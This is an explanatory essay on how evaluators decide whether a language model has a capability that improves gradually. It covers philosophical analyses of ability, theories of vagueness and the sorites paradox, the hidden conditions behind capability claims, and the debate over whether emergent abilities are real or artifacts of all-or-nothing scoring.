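# Deciding when an AI model has acquired a capability that improves gradually

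## What does it mean to say that a model has a capability?

Capability evaluation is the branch of AI research that studies what AI models can do. Evaluators usually give a model a set of tasks and report the percentage it completes. Most models improve at a task gradually, but developers and regulators use these results to make decisions that are often yes-or-no, such as whether to release a model.

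Suppose a developer is training a language model to repair faults in software, and tests four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) on the same 200 repair tasks. The earliest checkpoint solves 5 per cent of them, and the later ones solve 20, 45 and 80 per cent. Few people would say that the earliest checkpoint "can" repair software and most would say that the latest can, but opinions on the other two will differ. Some of that disagreement comes from the vagueness of the word "can", but much of it arises because people who make such claims rarely state which tasks they mean, how often the model has to succeed, or what help it may have.

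### Capability, performance and propensity

A test score records performance, which is what a model did on a given test under that test's conditions. A capability is what a model reliably succeeds at, under stated conditions, when it is in effect trying. A model can have a capability without showing it. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, class capabilities as dispositions, like an apple's ability to float, which it has even when it is nowhere near water. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to do otherwise.

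A model's performance can fall short of its capability. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an evaluator can limit how much they write. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that the same model can fail a problem under a tight limit but solve it when the evaluator raises the limit. The low score under the tight limit accurately records the model's performance but understates its capability. Performance can also exceed capability. Researchers who studied causal reasoning in GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, found that it had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on them would show little about its ability to reason about causes.

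*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to distinguish capability from propensity. A system has to choose the pot with more money. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. Even a slight preference for red will make the system fail, however good it is at comparing numbers. If the blue pot held $200, the system could have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

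The same paper expresses the difference mathematically. A common model of test results gives the probability of success on a task as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how steeply success rises with capability. When θ equals b, the probability is one half. More capability never lowers the probability. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only within a band. For example, a system that is too averse to risk or too reckless is likely to fail. The capability curve is smooth and becomes a step only as a grows without limit, so the formula gives no value of θ at which the system begins to be "able".

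Evaluators try to bring a model's performance up to its capability through elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and computing budget they use. They often place the model inside a scaffold (or harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

### The conditional analysis

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), analyzes in some detail what it means to say "this model can do X". It starts from an early twentieth-century idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Applied to models, the idea becomes that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Most of the analysis goes into defining those terms precisely.

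X has to be something an evaluator can check. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, someone has to choose vases to show him and decide what counts as a correct answer. Similarly, to test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, an evaluator needs a set of number pairs and the rule that the output must equal the sum of each pair.

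Whether a model has a capability also depends on what counts as the model. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every possible next token. Harding and Sharadin count only this function as the model. They treat the rest as background conditions: the program that cuts text into tokens, the procedure for picking the next one, the wording of the prompt, any content filters, and the scaffold. These are like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects the vases and the time he gets with each. They acknowledge that the boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model. On this view, a model combined with a very elaborate scaffold is a new model, so "the checkpoint cannot repair software" and "the checkpoint in its scaffold can" may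 both be true.

The definition includes a condition about trying because a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capability. A program that picks every token at random will sometimes produce a right answer, but nobody would credit it with an ability. Kevin, meanwhile, doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when he is in a dim room. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners therefore use a simpler definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions.

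They argue that this is too generous. Kevin might have memorised the vases in the test, or he might be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the fakes. If a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without adding the numbers. A real example is BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers wrote new examples to check how it did this and found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

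The full analysis excludes such cases. A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the test questions, the model's output succeeds at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do X, in a sense that implies no will or desire. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will answer 58 if the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and will still answer 57 if the question is rephrased as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever happens isn't attempting addition, because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. Nor is a model instructed to give a random number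 between 50 and 60, because its answer changes when only the wording has changed. A wrong answer can count as an attempt if it passes the same test.

The test does not work for every capability. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so an evaluator has few irrelevant changes to try. Behavioural evidence also cannot distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin concede both points and suggest that researchers will sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

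Under this analysis, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. The checkpoint that solved 90 of the 200 repair tasks had a success rate of 45 per cent. If 70 of its 110 failures were refusals or replies to some other question, it succeeded on 90 of 130 attempts, or 69 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. If a model skipped the hard tasks, this calculation would overstate its ability.

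The analysis does not specify how often a model must do something to do it "reliably". Harding and Sharadin say that this depends on the capability, and that for something like producing hate speech, an evaluator may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, counts a task as reliably solvable when the model's probability of solving it within a computing budget is at least δ, which may be any number above zero and up to one. The developer can therefore use the analysis to decide which outputs to count, but not whether 45 per cent is enough.

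The background conditions that an evaluator must hold fixed depend on the question. For a claim about the model in general, Harding and Sharadin would let the evaluator search for the conditions in which each model does best, even if each needs a different prompt. For a claim about a product, the evaluator should fix whatever the user cannot change, which for a commercial chatbot may be everything except the prompt. If a content filter blocked every harmful output, the model behind it would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but would lack that ability as deployed.

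The account is appealing partly because it makes sense of things evaluators already do. Worked examples in a prompt help get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. The account also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on human ratings of its answers. This training makes the model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but unusual prompts can still bring the behaviour out, and a little further training can restore it. Harding and Sharadin interpret this as a change in the model's propensity to write hate speech, not in its capability to do so.

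That last case also leads to a serious objection, which they raise themselves. If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The model would then still have the ability under this analysis, though most people would judge that the training had removed it. Philosophers made the same objection to the human version of the analysis in the 1960s, because a person may be unable even to try.

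The best reply uses an amendment from work on human abilities. On the amended version, a model can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X if it tried that action. An action is available to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model has no such action available, so it lacks the ability, as intuition suggests.

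This seems to answer the objection, but likelihood is a matter of degree, so anyone using the amended analysis must choose a minimum for one more quantity. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model, but they accept that if very little retraining brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. A developer who plans to publish a model's parameters has good reason to give that evidence a lot of weight, because others can then retrain the model.

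### The hidden parameters of a capability claim

The United States Department of Defense, as quoted by Beverley and colleagues, defines a capability as an ability to achieve an effect "under specified standards and conditions". Everyday claims about AI models tend to omit these standards and conditions, which include at least the range of tasks, the success rate, the computing budget, the scaffold, the prompt, and any filters.

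The range of tasks matters because a broad label can cover quite different skills. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, and gives the example of a model that can pick an answer out of one passage but fails to combine evidence from several paragraphs. Calling that model weak at reading comprehension would be too crude. Similarly, a checkpoint might fix bugs confined to a single file but fail on bugs spread across many files.

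An average success rate can hide differences between tasks. A score of 45 per cent on 200 tasks might mean that the checkpoint has a 45 per cent chance of solving each one. It might also mean that it always solves 90 of them and never solves the other 110. In that case, it can reliably repair one sort of fault, and the developer needs to find out which sort.

The two possibilities also lead to different scores when the checkpoint gets more attempts. Suppose it gets five attempts at each task, and the project's own tests show whether any of them worked. If every attempt has an independent 45 per cent chance of success, the score should rise to about 95 per cent. If the checkpoint always fails the same 110 tasks, the score stays at 45 per cent. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' practices, reports that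 some tests related to chemical and biological weapons use "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

The claim that the fourth checkpoint can repair software might be stated in full as follows: "Given a written bug report and the code of a Python project of up to 50,000 lines, the fourth checkpoint produces a repair that passes the project's tests for at least 75 per cent of reports. It has one attempt of at most 200,000 tokens, inside a scaffold that lets it read files, edit them and run code, with a standard prompt, no internet access and no content filter." If both checkpoints were tested under those conditions, the fourth's score of 80 per cent supports this claim, and the third's score of 45 per cent counts against the same claim about the third. If the claim allowed five attempts instead of one, it may be true of both.

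### Who needs a yes or a no

Developers need to judge whether a model has a capability more often than anyone else does. Under the European Union's code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models, signatories must assess risks before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must repeat the process until the risk is acceptable for every danger they have identified. Those dangers always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. Besides capabilities, developers must assess the model's propensities and what its surroundings allow it to do. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example of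 the framework such a company might adopt. It sets points during development at which the company runs its evaluations, and it calls for strong elicitation so that the company does not underestimate what the model can do.

Regulators and customers also need yes-or-no answers about capabilities, though often about what people can do with the model. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware with a certain model even if the model can't create malware by itself.

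People with different decisions to make will fill in the blanks differently. A company that wants to install repairs with no human review needs a high success rate on the first attempt, and may reject even the checkpoint that scores 80 per cent. If the 200 tasks were instead break-ins to computer networks, an agency that defends those networks would have to consider that an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, fifty attempts will produce at least one success about 92 per cent of the time, so the agency could reasonably say that the earliest checkpoint can already break into networks.

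## Why does gradual improvement leave no obvious point of acquisition?

A developer who states the tasks, the scaffold and the computing budget in full still has to choose a required success rate. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints, and each solves 0.1 percentage points more of the repair tasks than the one before, from 0.1 per cent at checkpoint 1 to 100 per cent at checkpoint 1,000. Even if the test conditions never change and the developer knows these rates exactly, it is hard to say which checkpoint is the first that can repair software. With only four checkpoints, at 5, 20, 45 and 80 per cent, the choice may look easy because the gaps are wide.

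### The sorites paradox

A gain of 0.1 percentage points seems too small to turn "cannot" into "can". But that thought leads to trouble:

1. Checkpoint 1 cannot repair software.
2. If any checkpoint cannot repair software, the next one cannot either.
3. Therefore, checkpoint 1,000 cannot repair software.

The conclusion is absurd because checkpoint 1,000 solves every task. The argument also works in reverse. If checkpoint 1,000 can repair software, and losing 0.1 points never removes the ability, then checkpoint 1 can repair software too, even though it fails 999 of every 1,000 tasks.

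Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap". The original version, which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, starts from two premises: one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one more grain never makes the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a series of cases, each slightly different from the next in a way that affects whether a word like "heap" applies. The word must also apply to the case at one end and not to the case at the other. Any capability that improves smoothly during training meets these conditions if the developer saves checkpoints often enough.

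Few people would deny the first premise, and the reasoning only applies the second premise 999 times, so the second premise is the natural one to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a separate reason for rejecting it, given by the logician George Boolos. The premise implies that if checkpoint 1 cannot repair software, then checkpoint 1,000 cannot, and nobody believes that conditional.

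However, rejecting the premise means denying that every checkpoint that cannot repair software is followed by another that cannot. In standard logic, it follows that somewhere in the series a checkpoint that cannot repair software comes just before one that can, even though the two differ by one task in a thousand. The developer seems to have to accept either the absurd conclusion or a sharp boundary that nobody can locate.

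One response is to stop using the vague word. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that logic applied only to precise language, and W. V. O. Quine later argued that the benefits of giving up vague terms outweighed the losses. A developer who replaces "can repair software" with "solves at least 75 per cent of these tasks" takes this approach, and checkpoint 750 is the first to qualify. But the new definition answers a different question from the original one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. People judge such a definition by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much of ordinary usage it preserves, so the developer would still have to defend 75 per cent against 70 or 80. Most recent theories keep the ordinary word and offer an explanation of what is wrong with the second premise.

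### Four theories of vagueness

Suppose checkpoint 500 is a borderline case, meaning "can repair software" neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. The main theories of vagueness disagree on what an evaluator should say about this checkpoint.

Timothy Williamson holds that the boundary exists but nobody can find it, a view known as epistemicism. According to *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* (Williamson, 1996), statements that use vague words are true or false, but in borderline cases we cannot know which. On this view, removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, and likewise one particular checkpoint, say the 613th, is the first that can repair software. The way people use a word fixes its boundary, but no one can know all the facts about usage or how they combine.

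Williamson adds that knowledge requires a margin for error. An evaluator who judges that checkpoint 612 cannot repair software is right only by luck, and so doesn't know it, because the same judgement about the almost identical checkpoint 613 would be wrong. An epistemicist would therefore report that checkpoint 500 solves 50 per cent of the tasks and either can or cannot repair software, but that nobody can know which. The epistemicist might also give a probability that it can.

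The main difficulty is believing that a sharp boundary exists. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argues that epistemicists must give some reason to think such boundaries exist and explain why we have no clear idea of what finding one would involve. It is hard to see how the rough habits of millions of speakers could place the boundary at checkpoint 613 rather than 614. Williamson replies that where usage favours neither side, the description is false by default, but other philosophers dispute this. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, find his explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory even though they assume for most of their paper that sharp cut-offs exist.

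Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented definition of "nice" numbers. A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 14, and studying the number 14 won't settle whether it is nice. On Fine's theory, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false.

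Suppose ordinary usage permits any required success rate from 40 to 80 per cent. Checkpoint 300 fails every permitted standard and checkpoint 900 meets them all, so checkpoint 300 cannot repair software and checkpoint 900 can. Checkpoint 500 meets some permitted standards and fails others, so a supervaluationist would report that the claim that it can repair software is neither true nor false. The evaluator could still say that if checkpoint 500 can repair software, checkpoint 600 can too, since the stronger checkpoint meets any standard that the weaker one meets. Fine's example of such a connection between claims is a blob on the border between pink and red. It is unsettled whether the blob is pink or whether it is red, but it is false that it is both.

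Under supervaluationism, "Some checkpoint is the first that can repair software" is true, because every permitted standard has a first checkpoint that meets it. Oddly, though, it isn't true of any particular checkpoint that it is the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, accepts such results because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. Another problem is that the limits of the range from 40 to 80 per cent are themselves vague, since it isn't clear that usage forbids a standard of 39 per cent. Fine himself later proposed a different approach.

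Ability comes in degrees, so perhaps truth does too. Dorothy Edgington and Nicholas Smith have both developed theories on which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Suppose the truth of "this checkpoint can repair software" rises evenly from 0.001 for checkpoint 1 to 1 for checkpoint 1,000. "Checkpoint 1 cannot repair software" is then true to degree 0.999. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second half of an "if … then" statement is less true than the first, the whole statement's degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. Each step of the sorites argument, such as "if checkpoint 499 cannot, checkpoint 500 cannot", is therefore true to degree 0.999, which explains why it is so tempting. But the small losses add up over 999 steps, so the conclusion that checkpoint 1,000 cannot repair software is true to degree 0.

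On this theory, the evaluator would report that "checkpoint 500 can repair software" is about half true. This degree of truth is different from a success rate or a probability. For example, a checkpoint that solved 95 per cent of the tasks might count as fully able, and its degree of truth would then be 1.

It is unclear what would make 0.5 the correct degree of truth and 0.4 wrong. Smith's answer is that a vague word can have several acceptable interpretations at once, so no single one has to be right. Compound sentences are also a problem, because many degree theories give "A and B" the lower of the two values. This makes "checkpoint 500 both can and cannot repair software" half true, when it looks simply false. Edgington avoids this by denying that the degrees of the parts always determine the degree of the whole. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, complains that critics have kept raising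 the objection since the 1970s despite several rebuttals, and offers a further rebuttal.

Diana Raffman's 1994 account of the paradox starts from how people judge such a series. An evaluator might take the checkpoints in order, say "cannot" each time, and switch to "can" at checkpoint 540. On Raffman's account, the evaluator's standards shift at that moment, so that checkpoint 539 and several before it now also seem able. The evaluator therefore never judges two neighbours differently in the same context, which makes the second premise seem true although it is false. Critics replied that this explains the psychology of the person judging, while the paradox concerns the series itself.

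Raffman's later 2014 theory no longer relies on shifting contexts. A vague word has many permissible stopping places even within one context, and no speaker has to stop where another does. When judging the ages of ballerinas, one competent speaker may stop applying "old" at 33 and another at 32. Each way of using the word has a last case to which it applies, so the second premise is false on each.

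Someone who accepted both of Raffman's ideas might say that checkpoint 500 can repair software if a programmer will check its work, but not otherwise. They would also accept that a colleague who drew the line elsewhere for the same purpose would not be mistaken. This creates a practical problem, because a developer who passes checkpoint 500 and a regulator who fails it may both be using the word correctly.

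The choice between these theories has limited practical importance for the developer, because the evaluators would all report the same success rate of 50 per cent, and none could name a first able checkpoint that everyone else must accept. They disagree only about whether there is any further fact about checkpoint 500. The lack of an agreed boundary does little harm until a decision depends on one. Williamson (2016) gives the example of a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. If the accused denies that it was a heap, a large fine may depend on what "heap" means.

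### Relative and absolute words

"Tall" and "empty" are both gradable predicates, meaning they can apply to different degrees, but only "empty" has an obvious cut-off. In *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), the linguist Christopher Kennedy calls words like "tall" relative. Height has no maximum, so the standard depends on context, and a tall jockey may be short for a basketball player. Naming the comparison group doesn't remove the vagueness, since some jockeys are borderline tall for a jockey. Kennedy calls words like "empty" absolute, because they refer to an end of a scale. A glass is empty when it contains nothing, and "completely empty" sounds natural, unlike "completely tall". Other absolute words, such as "wet", require only some amount above zero.

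"Solves every item on this test" works like "empty", because a single exception makes it false. If checkpoint 1,000 is the first to solve every item, the sharp boundary between it and checkpoint 999 isn't puzzling, since checkpoint 999 missed at least one. "Solves at least one item" works like "wet", because a small amount is enough to make it true. "Good at coding" works like "tall", because programming problems have no maximum difficulty and the standard depends on whether the model is compared with first-year students or professional engineers.

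People use absolute words loosely. They may call a theatre empty when two people are in it, or say that a model solves everything when it solves 998 tasks out of 1,000, but they will usually accept a correction. A natural boundary also may not be useful. If the marking key is wrong about one test item, a model that answers every item correctly will be marked wrong on that item and won't count as solving every item.

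"Good at coding" is also vague about which abilities count and how to combine them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes of words such as "intelligent". Suppose one checkpoint repairs 70 per cent of faults in a single file and 20 per cent of faults that span several files, while another repairs 50 and 40 per cent. With equal weights, both score 45 per cent. If four-fifths of a customer's faults are in single files, the first checkpoint would repair 60 per cent of them all and the second 48 per cent. If only a fifth are, the first would repair 30 per cent and the second 42 per cent. In the sorites argument, the developer can at least put the checkpoints in order, but when a capability has several dimensions, even the order may depend on the weights.

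Disputes over whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, show how hard it is to identify a point of acquisition. Helen Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that AI capabilities are so uneven that a system may meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another. Serious commentators claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

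### Three sources of doubt

An evaluator can have different reasons for being unsure whether a model has a capability at checkpoint 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how to tell them apart with a mother who wonders whether her son is obese. She can't tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index, and if she is still unsure, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. If some better method would give an answer, her uncertainty comes from the methods she has tried so far. If no possible method would, the likely cause is the concept of obesity itself.

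Developers don't know a checkpoint's true success rate and have to estimate it from a limited set of tasks. On a 200-task test, a checkpoint with a true rate of 50 per cent may easily score 45 or 55 per cent. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces this sampling error, but telling the checkpoint apart from the ones just before and after it would take millions of tasks.

Repeating the test won't show what the checkpoint could do under better elicitation, which might raise its score from 50 per cent to 70. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by trying stronger elicitation methods, but they can rarely be sure that no better method exists.

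Testing checkpoint 500 on every relevant task, with the best possible elicitation, would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from unsettled meaning. In 1902, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to indeterminate habits of language, not to anyone's ignorance of the case. Williamson would call it ignorance, but of a kind that testing can't remove, so his theory gives the developer no more reason to run another test than Peirce's does.

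University of Leeds' *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* describes a writer who isn't sure whether writing a blog post counts as procrastinating. If a psychologist in ideal conditions could know the answer, the writer is uncertain because of limited evidence. Many philosophers think that in a true borderline case even the psychologist could not know. An evaluator can apply the same test by imagining an investigator with unlimited tasks and perfect elicitation. If that investigator would still hesitate over whether checkpoint 500 can do the task, someone needs to decide what "can" should mean for the purpose at hand.

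Evaluators can also decide too soon that a question has no answer. The philosopher Israel Scheffler warned that calling a question indeterminate makes people stop investigating it. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question may sound pointless. Checkpoint 500 may likewise look borderline only because its average score combines results for one kind of fault that it always repairs and another that it never repairs.

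### Overlapping strategies in children

Developmental psychologists have found a similar hidden structure in how children learn. In *Emerging Minds* (1996), Robert Siegler described development as a series of overlapping waves. At any given age, a child uses several strategies for the same kind of problem, and development changes how often the child uses each. To add 3 and 9, a five-year-old may sometimes count up from one, sometimes count on from nine, and sometimes remember the answer. Siegler's model replaced earlier accounts, influenced by Jean Piaget, that often described development as a staircase on which a child thinks in one way until moving up to the next.

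Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed young children over several weeks and could often identify the problem on which a child first added by counting up from the larger number. But the children kept using their older methods for a long time afterwards, so knowing exactly when a child discovered the strategy didn't establish when the child had acquired the skill.

A language model might also solve some repair tasks by reproducing a fix from its training data and others by working out what the program does. Two checkpoints with the same score could then differ in how often they used each method, and the one that relied less on memory would probably do better on unfamiliar code. The comparison with children is only an analogy, but it gives evaluators a reason to study how a checkpoint succeeds as well as how often.

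### Vague terms at a distance

An image in *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that developers need not avoid words like "can" altogether. Hikers see a mountain that rises through the clouds. After hours of climbing, they notice a faint haze and wonder whether they are inside the cloud yet. The mist thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight. Later it thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the cloud, though nobody can say when they entered or left it.

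The hikers still had good reason to distinguish being in the cloud from being above it, because they had packed ropes for poor visibility and cameras for the view. Ord concludes that concepts like AGI and superintelligence are useful from far away but much less useful near their boundaries. Similarly, a developer may plan for models that can repair software without being able to name the checkpoint at which they will gain that ability. Around checkpoint 500, the success rate is more informative than the word "can", much as the distance the hikers could see was more informative than the word "cloud".

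In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that Ord's own milestones, such as AI that could take over from humanity, would become just as hard to apply as they came closer, and wanted measurable ones instead. Ord agreed that his were vague but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. With a precise milestone such as AI that can replace 99 per cent of current remote jobs, forecasters have to work out how hard the last 1 per cent will be to replace. Some of those jobs may stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with what the AI can do.

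## Do capabilities appear suddenly, or do the metrics make them seem to?

The series of 1,000 checkpoints assumes that a model's success rate rises evenly during training. If the rate instead jumped from almost zero to almost 100 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints, the developer could easily tell when the model acquired the capability. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities of language models appeared roughly this suddenly as the models grew larger. Others replied that the jumps came from how those researchers had scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

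### Reports of sudden jumps

CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* distinguishes two uses of the word "emergence". In the first, an ability is emergent if nobody designed it, so almost everything a neural network learns is emergent. The second, more recent use covers only abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as language models get larger, and the dispute is about these abilities.

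An early example came from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a "significant jump" in arithmetic between the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, cites accuracy on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion.

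*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

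Wei and colleagues measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, improved sharply on the same problems at about 10^23. On a test of truthful question answering, only the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models, with 280 billion parameters, did better than chance, scoring more than 20 per cent above it. Wei and colleagues didn't think these thresholds were fixed, and noted that better training data might lower them.

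### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Suppose a task calls for an answer of L tokens and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it gets the whole answer right is p^L.

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Average number right out of ten | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
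|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 95% | 90% |

The exact-match score changes with p at a rate of L × p^(L−1), so it rises slowly when p is low and quickly when p is close to 1. For ten-token answers, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.4 points to the score when p is 0.7, but about 9 when p is 0.99.

If p rose evenly across the developer's 1,000 checkpoints, from 0.1 to 100 per cent, the exact-match score on ten-token answers would stay below 10 per cent until checkpoint 795 and first exceed 90 per cent at checkpoint 990. A graph of the score would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, despite the steady rise in p.

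In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument to explain the reported jumps. They linked p to model size through the per-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the right token. Earlier research had found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss of a model with N parameters is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and the exact-match score is p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues offered this formula as an illustration and said their argument didn't depend on its exact form.

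Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump. They rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. Scored this way, the models improved smoothly with size.

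Small tests can make the jump look even sharper. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each token right, it gets only about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it has an 82 per cent chance of getting none right on a 200-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. The usual marking scheme gives full credit if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, the model goes from no credit to full credit when its probability for the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the overall score will jump.

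Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Other researchers had identified emergent abilities on it, and over 92 per cent of these appeared under either exact match or this multiple-choice scheme. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump under multiple-choice marking, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

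A rough calculation suggests that the formula can explain much of the jump in three-digit addition. If every answer had three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would imply values of p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The exact-match score rose faster between the last two models than between the first two (64 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 21), while p rose more slowly (about 0.44, compared with 0.64).

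### What the derivation leaves unexplained

The derivation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, a mistake in carrying a digit can spoil the next digit as well. They found that accuracy nevertheless fell roughly as the formula predicts when answers got longer. The original GPT-3 results fit the formula less well. The largest model got about 25 per cent of four-digit problems right and 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit ones. If each digit counts as one token, a score of 25 per cent on four-digit problems implies that p is about 0.71. The formula would then give 18 per cent on five-digit problems, nearly twice the actual score.

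The formula also assumes that p rises smoothly. Average loss over a large body of text may fall smoothly even when the loss on one task does not. Even if p does rise smoothly, the formula doesn't explain why a model's accuracy on each digit improves from 22 to 93 per cent.

Wei and colleagues had already written that exact match might make a series of small improvements look like emergence, and they found that loss on six of their tasks improved while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they considered the choice of metric "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. When the answer is a single token, L is 1 and the score is simply p, so p^L cannot explain the jump, though the threshold in multiple-choice marking may explain some of these cases.

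Berti and colleagues list several tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. They also dispute how Schaeffer and colleagues identified emergence in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a family of models by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. By Berti and colleagues' account, they required a result above 100. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. The finding that at most 5 of 39 metrics showed emergence therefore depends partly on a strict cut-off, and researchers can disagree about how steep a rise has to be to count as sudden.

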